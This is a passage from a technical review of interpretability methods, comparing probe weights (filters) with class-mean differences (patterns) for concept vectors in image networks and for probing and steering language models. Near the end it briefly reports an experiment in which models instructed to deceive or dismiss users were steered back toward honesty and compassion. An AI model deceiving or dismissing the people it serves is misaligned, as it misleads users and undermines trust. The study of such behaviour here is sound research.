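The filter's advantage also depends on low noise and on having enough examples with only one of *u* and *t*. With a noise variance of 1, the filter's error at 90 degrees rises from 2 to 27 degrees. If every concept example had *u* and no other example did, both methods would return (1, 1).

An analyst who has only the activations and the concept labels cannot tell which vector to trust. The same means and covariances would arise if the concept's own direction were (1, 0.6) and neuron 2 had more noise. In that case, the pattern would be exactly right and the filter would be 29 degrees off. The analyst needs information about *u* to choose between these explanations.

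### Matched pairs, balanced sets and joint regression

The most direct remedy is to compare each example with a copy that differs only in the concept. Anything the two copies share cancels out, even if nobody has labelled it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes such counterfactual data, such as an image with a dog replaced by a cat, as one way to make concept vectors more causally relevant. These pairs are easy to make for a timestamp but hard for "malignant" or "elderly", because any realistic edit changes many things at once. Editing can also leave traces, which become a new *u* if only one copy in each pair is edited.

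A balanced set makes *u* equally common in both groups. With 100 examples per group and the shares above, the rarer combinations have 20 examples each, so a balanced subset keeps 80 of the 200 examples, or 40 per group. Reweighting uses all 200. The analyst computes the difference of class means separately for examples with and without *u*, then averages the two results, which is as precise as having 64 examples per group with no imbalance. But ten yes-or-no properties define 1,024 combinations, many of which will be empty in a set of a few hundred examples. Neither method corrects for properties that nobody recorded.

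Regressing the activations on several labels at once doesn't require examples of every combination of labels. In the example, regression on *t* and *u* recovers a and b whatever the angle between them, given enough data. However, correlation between the labels increases the sampling error. At a correlation of *r*, the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which is 1.6 at the example's correlation of 0.6, 5.3 at 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99.

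In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show that the problem affects covariance-based vectors in trained networks. They audited a VGG16 whose training images contained no artificial microscope border, using skin images in which the border had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.94 with melanoma. The network could not have learned to rely on the border, yet the importance scores from both classifier-based CAVs and signal-CAVs stayed high. In a similar test, the signal-CAV assigned about 9% of the total importance to a timestamp that no training image contained. Three of the co-authors, Dreyer, Pahde and Samek, had helped develop the pattern-based vectors that the paper criticizes.

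Their method, ICON, considers all the labels together, including the outcome the network predicts. It finds the weighted combination of labels and the weighted combination of neurons with the greatest covariance, subtracts both from the data and repeats. It then divides the variance each combination explains among the original labels. In both artifact tests, ICON gave the unlearned artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers.

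Such methods depend heavily on sample size. In simulations with known answers, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 examples. Partial R², a conventional measure from multiple regression, needed about 5,000 examples to match ICON in the layer before the output.

However, ICON does not replace a concept vector, because it reports shares of variance and the direction it finds at each step corresponds to a mixture of labels. When two labels explain the same variance, no calculation can determine which one to credit. ICON assigns all of it to the label with the larger weight. This convention reduces false alarms but could hide a weaker property that the network uses.

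Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following up ICON's results with other tests. ICON's results suggested that a network that detected binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy was using sex as a shortcut. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the chance level of 50%.

### Forcing concept vectors apart

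Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, instead adjust the vectors after estimating them. They start from pattern-CAVs for many concepts and minimise

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Here L_CAV is the squared error of the pattern regressions, and each row of C is one concept vector. If the vectors have length one, CCᵀ contains their cosine similarities, so the second term is zero only when all the vectors are at right angles to each other. α sets the strength of this penalty, which can also weight chosen pairs more heavily.

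The tests used photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes and FunnyBirds images in which each beak type came with a particular tail 70% of the time. The vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal, while their average AUC fell only slightly. The effect on separability varied by concept, and on the celebrity photographs in VGG16 it rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". A very large α made the AUC collapse, because vectors can be orthogonal without representing anything.

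The adjusted vectors were also more selective when used to change images. In selected examples from an image generator, adding the original "necktie" vector also produced moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted vector added mainly the necktie. In another test, a timestamp appeared on 40% of the training images of blond people and on 0.5% of the others. A white box appeared on half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the timestamp with P-ClArC and the original vector helped slightly on stamped images but greatly reduced accuracy on clean ones. With the adjusted vector, the network did well on both.

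Better selectivity does not show that the vectors match the true directions. In the necktie and beard example, the two class mean differences are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Turning both outwards by the same amount until they are at right angles gives exactly the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). But if the true directions are 45 degrees apart, the same procedure leaves each vector 22.5 degrees off, compared with 17 degrees before the adjustment. "Beard" and "moustache" may well share a direction for facial hair, and forcing their vectors to be orthogonal would remove it from at least one of them.

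Erogullari and colleagues use AUC as a proxy for what they call directional correctness, although a badly tilted vector can still have a high AUC. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) likewise find that a classifier's accuracy alone does not reliably indicate whether its vector captures the intended concept. Comparing the adjusted vectors with reference directions from paired images would be a more direct test.

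### Loud artifacts

A second property can dominate the pattern even when it hardly correlates with the concept. The covariance between a neuron and the label is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, so a neuron with a large standard deviation can have a large entry in the pattern even if its correlation with the label is very small. Haufe and colleagues raise this problem for EEG, where an artifact that correlates only slightly with the task may outweigh a much weaker brain signal that correlates strongly with it.

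Suppose neuron 1 has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with a balanced label of +1 or −1. Neuron 2 has a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of 0.05. Their covariances with the label are 0.8 and 2.5, so the class mean difference is (1.6, 5), which points mostly along neuron 2. If the neurons vary independently within each class, the LDA weights point almost exactly along neuron 1.

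The small correlation could be due to chance, which typically produces correlations of around 0.1 with 100 examples. That is enough to give neuron 2 a covariance of about 5. The layer of ViT-B/16 where FastCAV did far worse than an SVM may be an example of this.

Haufe and colleagues do not consider the covariance map technically wrong, because the artifact does vary with the label. They suggest looking at correlations to find channels where the signal is both strong and closely related to the task. In the example, the correlations of 0.8 and 0.05 rank the neurons correctly. But correlations do not measure how far the concept moves each neuron, so they are a poor choice for adding or removing the concept.

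Another option is a searchlight analysis, which trains a classifier on a small neighbourhood around each point in the brain and maps its accuracy instead of its weights. High accuracy shows that the neighbourhood contains information about the label somewhere. The neurons in a network layer usually have no comparable spatial arrangement, except for the image positions in a convolutional grid.

### Concepts that leave the means unchanged

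Suppose a neuron's activation is +3 or −3, equally often, when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The mean is zero in both classes, so the difference of class means is zero, although the size of the activation identifies the concept perfectly. A linear score along this neuron has an AUC of 0.5. Squaring the activation separates the classes, because the square is 9 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but the analyst has to suspect that the concept changes the variance before trying it.

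Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, point out that linear models test only for correlation, and that a lack of correlation implies independence in general only for jointly Gaussian variables. A yes-or-no label is never jointly Gaussian with an activation. A zero in a pattern-CAV therefore means only that the neuron's average activation is the same with and without the concept. Concluding that the neuron's activation is independent of the concept requires an assumption about how the concept affects it.

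The concept can also lie in the relation between neurons, as in the earlier XOR images. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the concept is present and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. Each neuron alone has the same distribution in both groups, so the difference of class means is zero. The product of the two neurons is 1 with the concept and −1 without it, so a difference of class means computed on products would detect the concept. However, a layer of 500 neurons has 124,750 such pairs, and a pattern over products is not a direction in activation space. No single vector could add this concept in both cases. For example, adding (0, 2) turns (1, −1) into (1, 1), as intended, but turns (−1, 1) into (−1, 3).

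Such cases are also a problem for the definition of importance that favours patterns in benchmarks. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it depends statistically on the label on its own, and neither neuron in this example does. They acknowledge this problem for ordinary photographs, where an object can appear anywhere and the information may lie in dependencies between pixels. Changes in position are easier to handle than these dependencies. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that classifiers designed to tolerate changes in position, or to take position into account, consistently produced vectors that captured the concept better.

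### Concepts with several directions

A label such as "medical device" may cover several things that a network represents separately. Suppose one kind of device shifts the activation by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1). If the two kinds are equally common, the difference of class means is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each shift. If 90% of the examples show the first kind, the difference is (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the first shift and 0.11 with the second. So the vector depends on how the analyst collected the examples.

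Projecting out the average direction, (0.5, 0.5), removes only part of the concept. The two kinds of device move to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), while images without a device stay at (0, 0), so later layers could still tell all three groups apart. An analyst who knows the kinds can compute one vector for each, and some researchers represent a concept as a subspace with several dimensions instead of a line. If the kinds are unlabelled, a weak or unstable mean difference may be the only sign that there is more than one.

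ICON's unexplained share is a more general warning sign. In a network that predicted age from brain scans, the 30 labelled concepts and age itself left about 22% of the variance in the prediction unexplained. This share could come from a missing label or from a concept that the network represents non-linearly, and the figure doesn't show which. Rane and colleagues list this among the method's limits.

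### What filters and patterns imply about causes

Even a correct pattern shows only that a property and an activation vary together. Weichwald and colleagues used the standard theory of causal diagrams to derive rules for what can be concluded about causes from two kinds of test. An encoding test, like a pattern, checks whether a feature on its own varies with the label. A decoding test, like a filter, checks whether the feature still helps to predict the label once all the other features are known.

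The conclusions also depend on whether the label or the activity came first. In a stimulus-based experiment, the researcher sets the label at random and then measures the activity. In a response-based experiment, the label is a response that follows the activity, such as a movement or an answer.

| Encoding test | Decoding test | Label is a randomised stimulus | Label is a later response |
|---|---|---|---|
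| Positive | Positive | Effect of the stimulus | Possible cause of the response |
| Positive | Negative | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| Negative | Positive | Context only | Context only |
| Negative | Negative | Neither effect nor context | Neither cause nor context |

A suppressor belongs in the third row because it only provides context for interpreting another feature. In either kind of experiment, the decoding test alone is inconclusive, since it can flag a suppressor or miss a real effect. For example, if a stimulus changes feature 1 and feature 1 changes feature 2, feature 2 doesn't improve decoding once feature 1 is known, even though the stimulus affected it.

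The rules assume that the tests find every dependence and that no two causal paths cancel exactly. "Direct" means direct among the measured features, so measuring another feature can change what counts as direct.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG from 18 men who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Comparing the two tests, they concluded that rhythms over the motor or visual areas, or both, responded directly to the instruction, while rhythms in higher areas, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, responded only through other brain activity. Neither test alone could have separated these two groups of rhythms.

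Adding timestamps to randomly chosen images to compute a concept vector is a stimulus-based experiment. If a neuron's mean activation then changes, the neuron must respond to the timestamp, perhaps through other neurons. We cannot infer this from collected photographs, because the label may share a cause with something else in the picture. Mehrafarin and Konstas labelled hidden states by whether the model's answer was correct, which is closer to a response-based design. A neuron could have a higher mean before correct answers because it contributes to them, or because it responds to easy questions.

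Finding a concept in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. In the microscope experiment, ICON found the border in the early layers of both the clean network and one that had learned the shortcut, but the clean network filtered it out before the final layers.

### Whether suppressors deserve credit

If a model's output depends on a suppressor, an explanation that gives the suppressor zero importance seems incomplete. The sensitivity axiom, a common formal requirement, supports this view. It requires a feature to get some importance if two inputs differ only in that feature and receive different predictions. For a model that computes x₁ − x₂ to cancel a heartbeat, x₂ must therefore get some importance, but a pattern gives it none.

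The requirement also has a practical reason, which is that a developer who wants to discard unused inputs must keep the suppressor because the model would be less accurate without it. Weichwald and colleagues also object to calling such features confounds, since the name suggests that they spoil the interpretation of everything else. They think it is useful that decoding models can find suppressors, because a suppressor reveals something about how the measured features influence one another.

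Haufe and colleagues (2026) reply that axioms of this kind are sensible checks but do not define a correct explanation. The weights (1, −1) could arise because the second feature cancels noise, or because two independent features both carry evidence about the label. Telling these cases apart requires the data. Wilming and colleagues add that changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed creates inputs unlike any in the data, because the two features normally vary together. The resulting change in the output may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

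Crediting suppressors can also lead to bad decisions. A doctor may mistake a suppressor for a risk factor, as in the earlier example of age and blood pressure. Wilming and colleagues note that a doctor who knows the feature is unrelated to the disease may instead distrust a sound model.

Advice on how to change a prediction carries a similar risk. Altering a suppressor can change the model's output without changing the real outcome, so Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply such advice to that outcome.

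*Feature salience* (2026) describes the corresponding mistake with shortcuts. A model may give weight to a watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the image. An importance map would then highlight the watermark even though the model does not use it as evidence for a class. Models trained on images in which the watermark was unrelated to the class did equally well with and without it, so high importance did not mean they would fail without it.

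Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several questions. Haufe and colleagues distinguish a regulator who asks whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a physician who asks whether a model relies on features without biological relevance, and a developer who wants a list of every feature the model uses. Suppressors belong on the developer's list. The regulator and physician need to know what role a feature plays, which requires examining both the model and the data. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that both influence the model and are associated with the label. That would suit the physician but hide suppressors from the developer.

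The case for giving suppressors credit is weaker for concept vectors than for the inputs of a deployed model. The weights in a filter-CAV belong to a classifier that the analyst trained separately. A suppressor neuron helps that classifier detect the concept, but the network being studied may combine its neurons quite differently.

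## Detecting a concept versus changing it in language models

A probe is a classifier or regression trained on a model's activations, so its weights are a filter. Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs. The usual steering vector is the difference between the class means, which is the pattern. Researchers can compare the filter and the pattern by adding each to the hidden state and measuring how much the output changes.

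Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, describe the difference geometrically. Probing requires the normal to the boundary between two classes, while steering requires the direction that moves an activation from one class to the other. These directions are the same if all other variation is at right angles to the concept. They differ in the earlier heartbeat example because the boundary has to run parallel to the heartbeat's direction, (1, 1), so the boundary's normal is 45 degrees away from the signal.

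Researchers still use both kinds of vector for steering. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) takes probes that separate pairs of emotions in LLaMA-3-70B, scales their weights to length one and uses them as steering vectors. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a logistic probe to predict whether a model will call an external tool, but a mean-difference vector to make the call more or less likely.

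The mean difference has also been used as a probe, which Marks and Tegmark introduced as "mass-mean probing" in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements. They first concluded that it identified truth directions better than other linear probes did. A later abstract on the website of IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, states that mean-difference probes generalise about as well as other probes, but their directions have more influence on the model's outputs.

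Sadeghi and Becker point out that such comparisons test two fixed directions, each at a chosen strength. The comparisons don't show whether some direction between the two would steer better, or whether the more effective direction works better only because it disturbs the model more.

### From filter to pattern in one formula

To test the directions in between, Sadeghi and Becker use a family of vectors with one adjustable number, λ:

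w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ_W is the within-class covariance and Δμ is the class mean difference. This is LDA with a ridge penalty. It gives the LDA filter at λ = 0 and turns towards the direction of Δμ as λ grows.

Along a principal direction of the noise with variance *v*, the formula multiplies the mean difference by 1/(v + λ). The Gaussian example from the neuroimaging work has two such directions, with variances of 1.11 and 0.057. At λ = 0, the multiplier for the lower-variance direction is about 20 times the multiplier for the higher-variance direction.

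The same λ has a different effect in different models because their activations differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per neuron, which is about 0.01 in one of their models and several thousand in another. In the Gaussian example, τ is (1.02 + 0.15)/2 = 0.585. At λ = τ, the quiet direction gets 2.6 times the boost of the loud one, and at λ = 10τ it gets only 1.2 times.

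The next table lists members of the family from one end to the other. The last column gives each vector's cosine similarity with the mean difference, which is also the share of a fixed-length push that goes in the mean difference's direction.

| λ | Direction | Angle from Δμ | AUC | Share of push along Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 63° | 0.9995 | 0.45 |
| 0.1τ | (1, 1.44) | 55° | 0.999 | 0.57 |
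| τ | (1, 0.41) | 22° | 0.991 | 0.93 |
| 10τ | (1, 0.05) | 3° | 0.983 | 1.00 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.982 | 1.00 |

The LDA filter detects the concept better than the pattern does, but it steers less than half as strongly if the model's behaviour responds only to the push along the mean difference. The compromise at λ = τ keeps 93% of the steering effect.

In this example, the best detector is at λ = 0 because the covariance is known exactly. A language model's hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and analysts usually have fewer examples than that, so the estimated covariance has no inverse. As λ approaches zero, the vector's direction approaches that of the part of the mean difference that is perpendicular to all the variation within the training classes. Along that direction, every training example of a class gets the same score, so the classes are perfectly separated. New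 texts may not separate as well, so the best detector in practice has a larger λ.

### Steering with a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested the family in three models that their developers had trained to follow instructions: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They worked at a layer a little before the middle of each model and used two main concepts:

- For truthfulness, they took the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with 5,882 answers labelled true or false. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the likeliest false one.
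- For sentiment, they took 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They cut each held-out review after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

They computed the directions from half of the data and measured both probing and steering on the other half.

A hard enough push along almost any direction will change a model's output, so they compared directions using pushes that disturbed its predictions on unrelated text equally. They measured this disturbance as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering, on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The divergence is zero when the predictions match and grows as they differ more. For each model and concept, the target was the divergence caused by a push along the mean difference, sized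 at 10% of the hidden state's length in LLaMA and Qwen and 1% in Gemma. They then estimated how strongly every other direction steered at that same divergence.

Probing worked best near λ = τ, where the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98. The AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. In all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best between λ = 10τ and λ = 316τ, much closer to the mean difference.

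The table gives each steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. Sadeghi and Becker chose the "best λ" by finding the strongest direction on one part of the held-out data, then measured that direction's effect on the rest. The last two columns come from a control experiment that used matching texts for probing and steering.

| Concept and model | λ = τ | Best λ | λ = τ, matched texts | Best λ, matched texts |
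|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction clearly beat the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction was 27% to 56% stronger than it.

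Much of the sentiment result came from computing the directions on different texts from those used for steering. In the main experiment, the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but steering took place after a much shorter prompt with a fixed ending. The mean difference probably included features of long reviews that had no effect on the short prompts, and a moderate λ suppressed some of them. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. This control also used shorter texts, which made sentiment slightly harder to detect, so matching the texts may not explain the whole change.

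The direction at λ = τ beat the mean difference in only one case in the table, Gemma's truthfulness result with matched texts. The control left out an instruction to answer literally and carefully, and without that instruction the mean difference's effect fell by two thirds. The high ratios therefore mostly reflect the mean difference's weaker effect.

### Why the mean difference steers

Sadeghi and Becker also checked whether the simple assumption behind the Gaussian table explains their results. If only the push along Δμ matters, a direction's effect relative to the mean difference should be

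cosine with Δμ × (strength allowed for the direction / strength allowed for Δμ)

The directions near the best probes had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. They disturbed the model less per unit of length, so the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but this did not make up for the angle. For example, a cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.5 times as hard give a predicted effect of 0.38.

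Across the whole family, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 and correctly located the best steering directions in all six cases. The formula also shows how an intermediate direction can steer better than the mean difference. Its cosine may be slightly lower, but it may also avoid some of the components that disturb the model, allowing a stronger push within the budget.

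The formula's predictions were too low for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen. In Qwen at λ = 100τ, it predicted 1.19 times the mean difference's effect, but the measured value was 1.51 times. Some of the steering there must come from parts of the vector perpendicular to the mean difference.

Detection and steering differed most in Gemma. Its mean differences steered the model, although their AUCs were not far above chance, at 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. They contained a large component that neither separated the classes nor affected the behaviour. This component adds noise to every score, but it does not cancel the useful part of the vector during steering.

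Poor separation can still be a sign that a vector will steer unreliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and finds that mean-difference vectors steer more reliably when they separate the two classes better. Steering is also more reliable when the pairs of examples differ in similar directions, since a single vector then describes most of those differences.

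### How general the result is

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using six members of the family instead of fourteen. For each combination of depth, model and concept, they found the range of directions statistically tied for best at probing and the range tied for best at steering. The steering range was closer to the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

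This rule allows the two ranges to overlap, but in 55 of the 59 cases they did not. The 60 combinations come from only three models and two concepts, so they are not 60 independent confirmations. The result also shows only which part of the family is better. It does not establish that the pure mean difference is best, since at several depths an intermediate direction beat it for truthfulness too.

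Sadeghi and Becker found a similar result when they rotated the hidden state towards a vector instead of adding the vector to it. In the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to reach the budget, steering again worked better with directions nearer the mean difference.

The mean difference and the probe differed less on a third concept, abstention. The researchers asked the models 4,000 factual questions from a dataset called PopQA and looked for a direction that would make them say "I don't know". They focused on wrong answers that a model seldom repeated when asked again. The mean difference turned 44% of these into abstentions in LLaMA, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma, measured as the rise over no steering. The probe turned 32%, 28% and 18%. Cross-validation had chosen a λ of between 3τ and 32τ for most of these probes, so they were already partway to the mean difference.

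Sadeghi and Becker also used the two vectors together, selecting questions with the probe and steering only those with the mean difference. They compared this with steering every question at a strength that lost the same number of correct answers. Selective steering raised abstentions on the uncertain errors by 29 points versus 25 in LLaMA, 25 versus 12 in Qwen and 17 versus 15 in Gemma.

Filters and patterns have to be moved from one model to another in different ways, which is further evidence that they are different kinds of object. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the hidden states of the three models. A steering vector is a change in the hidden state, so it can be moved by applying the map from the first model to the second. A probe turns a hidden state into a score, so moving it requires the transpose of the map from the second model to the first.

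Gemma's mean differences had 62% to 81% of the effect of LLaMA's and Qwen's own mean differences when transferred to those models with the rule for steering vectors. The same vectors had almost no effect or a slightly negative one when transferred with the rule for probes. Patterns and filters likewise change in opposite ways when an analyst rescales a neuron.

For truthfulness and sentiment, the steering effects are changes in probabilities. Steering can improve the margin for the true answer without changing which answer the model gives. Similarly, doing little harm to next-word prediction on neutral sentences does not guarantee that a whole reply will be fluent.

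### Why plain regression inflates quiet directions

The probes near λ = τ already have a fair amount of regularisation, a penalty or adjustment that keeps the weights small. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show what can happen without any by comparing ordinary least squares with ridge regression on numeric labels, such as a year.

In coordinates that follow the principal directions of the activations, each weight has a simple formula. If *c* is the covariance between the label and the activations along one direction, *v* is the variance of the activations along it and *n* is the number of examples, then

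weight = c / (v + λ/n)

With λ = 0, this is the plain least-squares filter. Increasing λ also moves the weights from the filter toward the pattern, because they become proportional to *c*, the regression pattern for a graded label.

With λ = 0, sampling noise can produce large weights on directions unrelated to the label. In a sample of n examples, such a direction's covariance with the label is typically about sd × s/√n, where sd is the standard deviation along the direction and s is that of the label. Dividing by the variance along the direction, sd², gives a weight of about s/(sd × √n), which grows without limit as sd approaches zero.

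The next table shows this calculation for three invented directions. It assumes 8,000 examples, a label with a standard deviation of 1 and a ridge penalty of λ = 10,000, so λ/n = 1.25. Only the first direction is related to the label, with a correlation of 0.5.

| Direction | Standard deviation | Covariance with label | Plain weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the label | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
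| Quiet and unrelated | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
| Loud and unrelated | 160 | 1.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The plain filter gives the low-variance, unrelated direction more than four times the weight of the real one. Ridge regression removes this error and only slightly reduces the weight on the real direction. The covariance column, which is the limit of a very strong penalty, has its largest entry for the high-variance, unrelated direction, but a moderate penalty avoids this error too.

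Emneby and colleagues note that a high-variance direction unrelated to the label gets zero weight in that limit. This is true for the whole population, but in a sample the direction can have a large covariance with the label by chance, as in the table.

### Changing a person's birth year

Emneby and colleagues tested these predictions in Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century, each of the form "[name] was born in 19". They fitted probes to predict the birth year from the layer 8 hidden state at the last token of the name.

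To test a direction, they swapped information between two people:

1. Take a base prompt about one person, say someone born in the 1920s, and a source prompt about another, born in the 1980s.
2. Measure where each hidden state lies along the direction.
3. Move the base hidden state along the direction until it has the source's value, and leave everything else unchanged.
4. Let the model continue, and average the ten possible decade digits according to their probabilities.

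If the model uses the direction for birth years, its answer should move from the 1920s towards the 1980s. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the model's expected decade and the source's true decade, so lower is better. The reference method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to make these swaps work instead of to predict the year.

| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Typical error after swap | Angle from DAS |
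|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.07 | 13.7 | 3.7 decades | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 2.7 decades | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 2.5 decades | 0° |

The plain probe predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction was no better than doing nothing. The ridge regression direction worked nearly as well as the direction trained on swaps, even though its fit used no information about interventions. The researchers chose λ from about a dozen values using the intervention loss on the same data. This slightly favours ridge regression but cannot explain its large advantage over the plain probe.

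As λ grew to 10,000, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction and the swaps worked better. Beyond that, they worked less well. Loud (high-variance) directions are a plausible reason. The largest principal component of these activations had a variance of 25,570, about the same as the loud direction in the invented example, and the best ridge direction had little weight on it.

The plain probe fails partly because its swaps are small. Natural values vary about 13 times less along its direction than along the ridge direction, so swapping them moves the hidden state much less. Sadeghi and Becker instead pushed along each direction until the side effect reached the same level. The swap test measures only whether the differences that occur naturally along a direction affect the output.

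To check whether the plain probe had spread a useful direction over many small components, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS on the 100 components with the largest weights in that probe. They found no combination that changed the model's answer, but these components accounted for only about a third of the probe's squared weight.

Testing the plain probe on held-out names would have exposed the problem in Llama, because its prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while ridge regression's barely changed. But the same kind of check failed in a second experiment, on a small transformer that predicts sequences from a known random process. The plain probe was ten times as accurate as ridge regression on held-out sequences, yet intervening with it barely changed the output. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions, not by prediction accuracy.

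This evidence comes from one language model and uses numerical labels, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers for yes-or-no labels. It shows that the plain filter can fail badly, but it doesn't show that ridge regression will always find a direction the model uses.

### When probe weights and mean differences agree

In some experiments, the choice hardly matters because the two vectors are almost the same. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained logistic probes to tell honest replies from dishonest ones and compassionate replies from dismissive ones. They compared the weights with the mean differences at every layer of two models:

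| Trait | Model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99 |
| Compassion | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.98 |
| Honesty | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 |
| Honesty | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.80 |

They then steered with the probe weights and largely restored honesty and compassion in models instructed to deceive or dismiss the user. This is weak evidence for steering with filters, because the weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean difference, with a cosine of at least 0.94. The median cosine for Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes was at most 0.30. If only the component along the mean difference matters, steering with their weights would typically lose at least 70% of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference.

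Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower value for honesty in Qwen to overlap between the classes, which makes the classifier rotate its boundary to improve accuracy. The formula for penalised logistic regression supports this. Its weight vector is proportional to a sum of the training activations, each multiplied by the classifier's error on that example:

w ∝ Σᵢ (tᵢ − pᵢ) aᵢ

Here tᵢ is the label (1 or 0), pᵢ is the predicted probability and aᵢ is the activation. If the errors are equally large for all examples in a class, the sum points along the mean difference. This roughly holds when the classes are far apart compared with their spread, or when the penalty is so heavy that every prediction stays near one half. When the classes overlap, the difficult examples have larger errors and pull the vector away from the mean difference.

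The amount of data matters too. Herbster and colleagues had 50 honest and 50 dishonest replies per model, far too few to estimate how thousands of neurons vary together. Mehrafarin and Konstas had roughly ten thousand training states for a typical task, enough for their probes to learn to cancel noise, and their classes overlapped, so cancelling it improved the fit. They also standardised each neuron before fitting, which changes how strongly the penalty acts on neurons whose activations vary little. Even with plenty of data and little penalty, the filter and pattern vectors would agree if the mean difference lay along a principal direction of the noise.

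*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), an intermediate case, looks for directions that distinguish reasoning from memorisation. The cosine between probe weights and mean differences averaged 0.85 across layers, ranging from above 0.95 in the earliest layers to just above 0.75 near layer 15. The paper treats this agreement between two "independently derived" estimates as evidence of real structure in the model. But both estimates used the same labelled examples, so both could also reflect accidental features of those examples, as the image-model vectors from FastCAV and SVMs appeared to do.

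Fitting each vector twice, on different examples, is a better check. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits its topics in half and compares the directions fitted on each half. In one model, the agreement was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights on English texts, but 0.11 and −0.02 on Yoruba texts. Neither method found a repeatable direction for Yoruba, so neither vector would be a sound basis for steering.

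### Mean differences that do not isolate the concept

A repeatable mean difference can represent something other than the intended concept. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts with and without changes meant to evoke six metacognitive states. The six mean differences were very similar, because each mostly represented that the prompt had been modified. In every model, a single direction accounted for at least 68% of the variation among these differences. Adding one of these vectors to a hidden state would therefore mainly add the signal for a modified prompt.

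The trained probes for the six states were nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B. The paper takes this to mean that the probes found the specific directions that the mean differences had missed. That may be right, but unrelated noise in the weights would also produce nearly perpendicular vectors in a space with this many dimensions. A more direct way to remove the shared signal is to compare each modified prompt with one that has an equally large but irrelevant modification.

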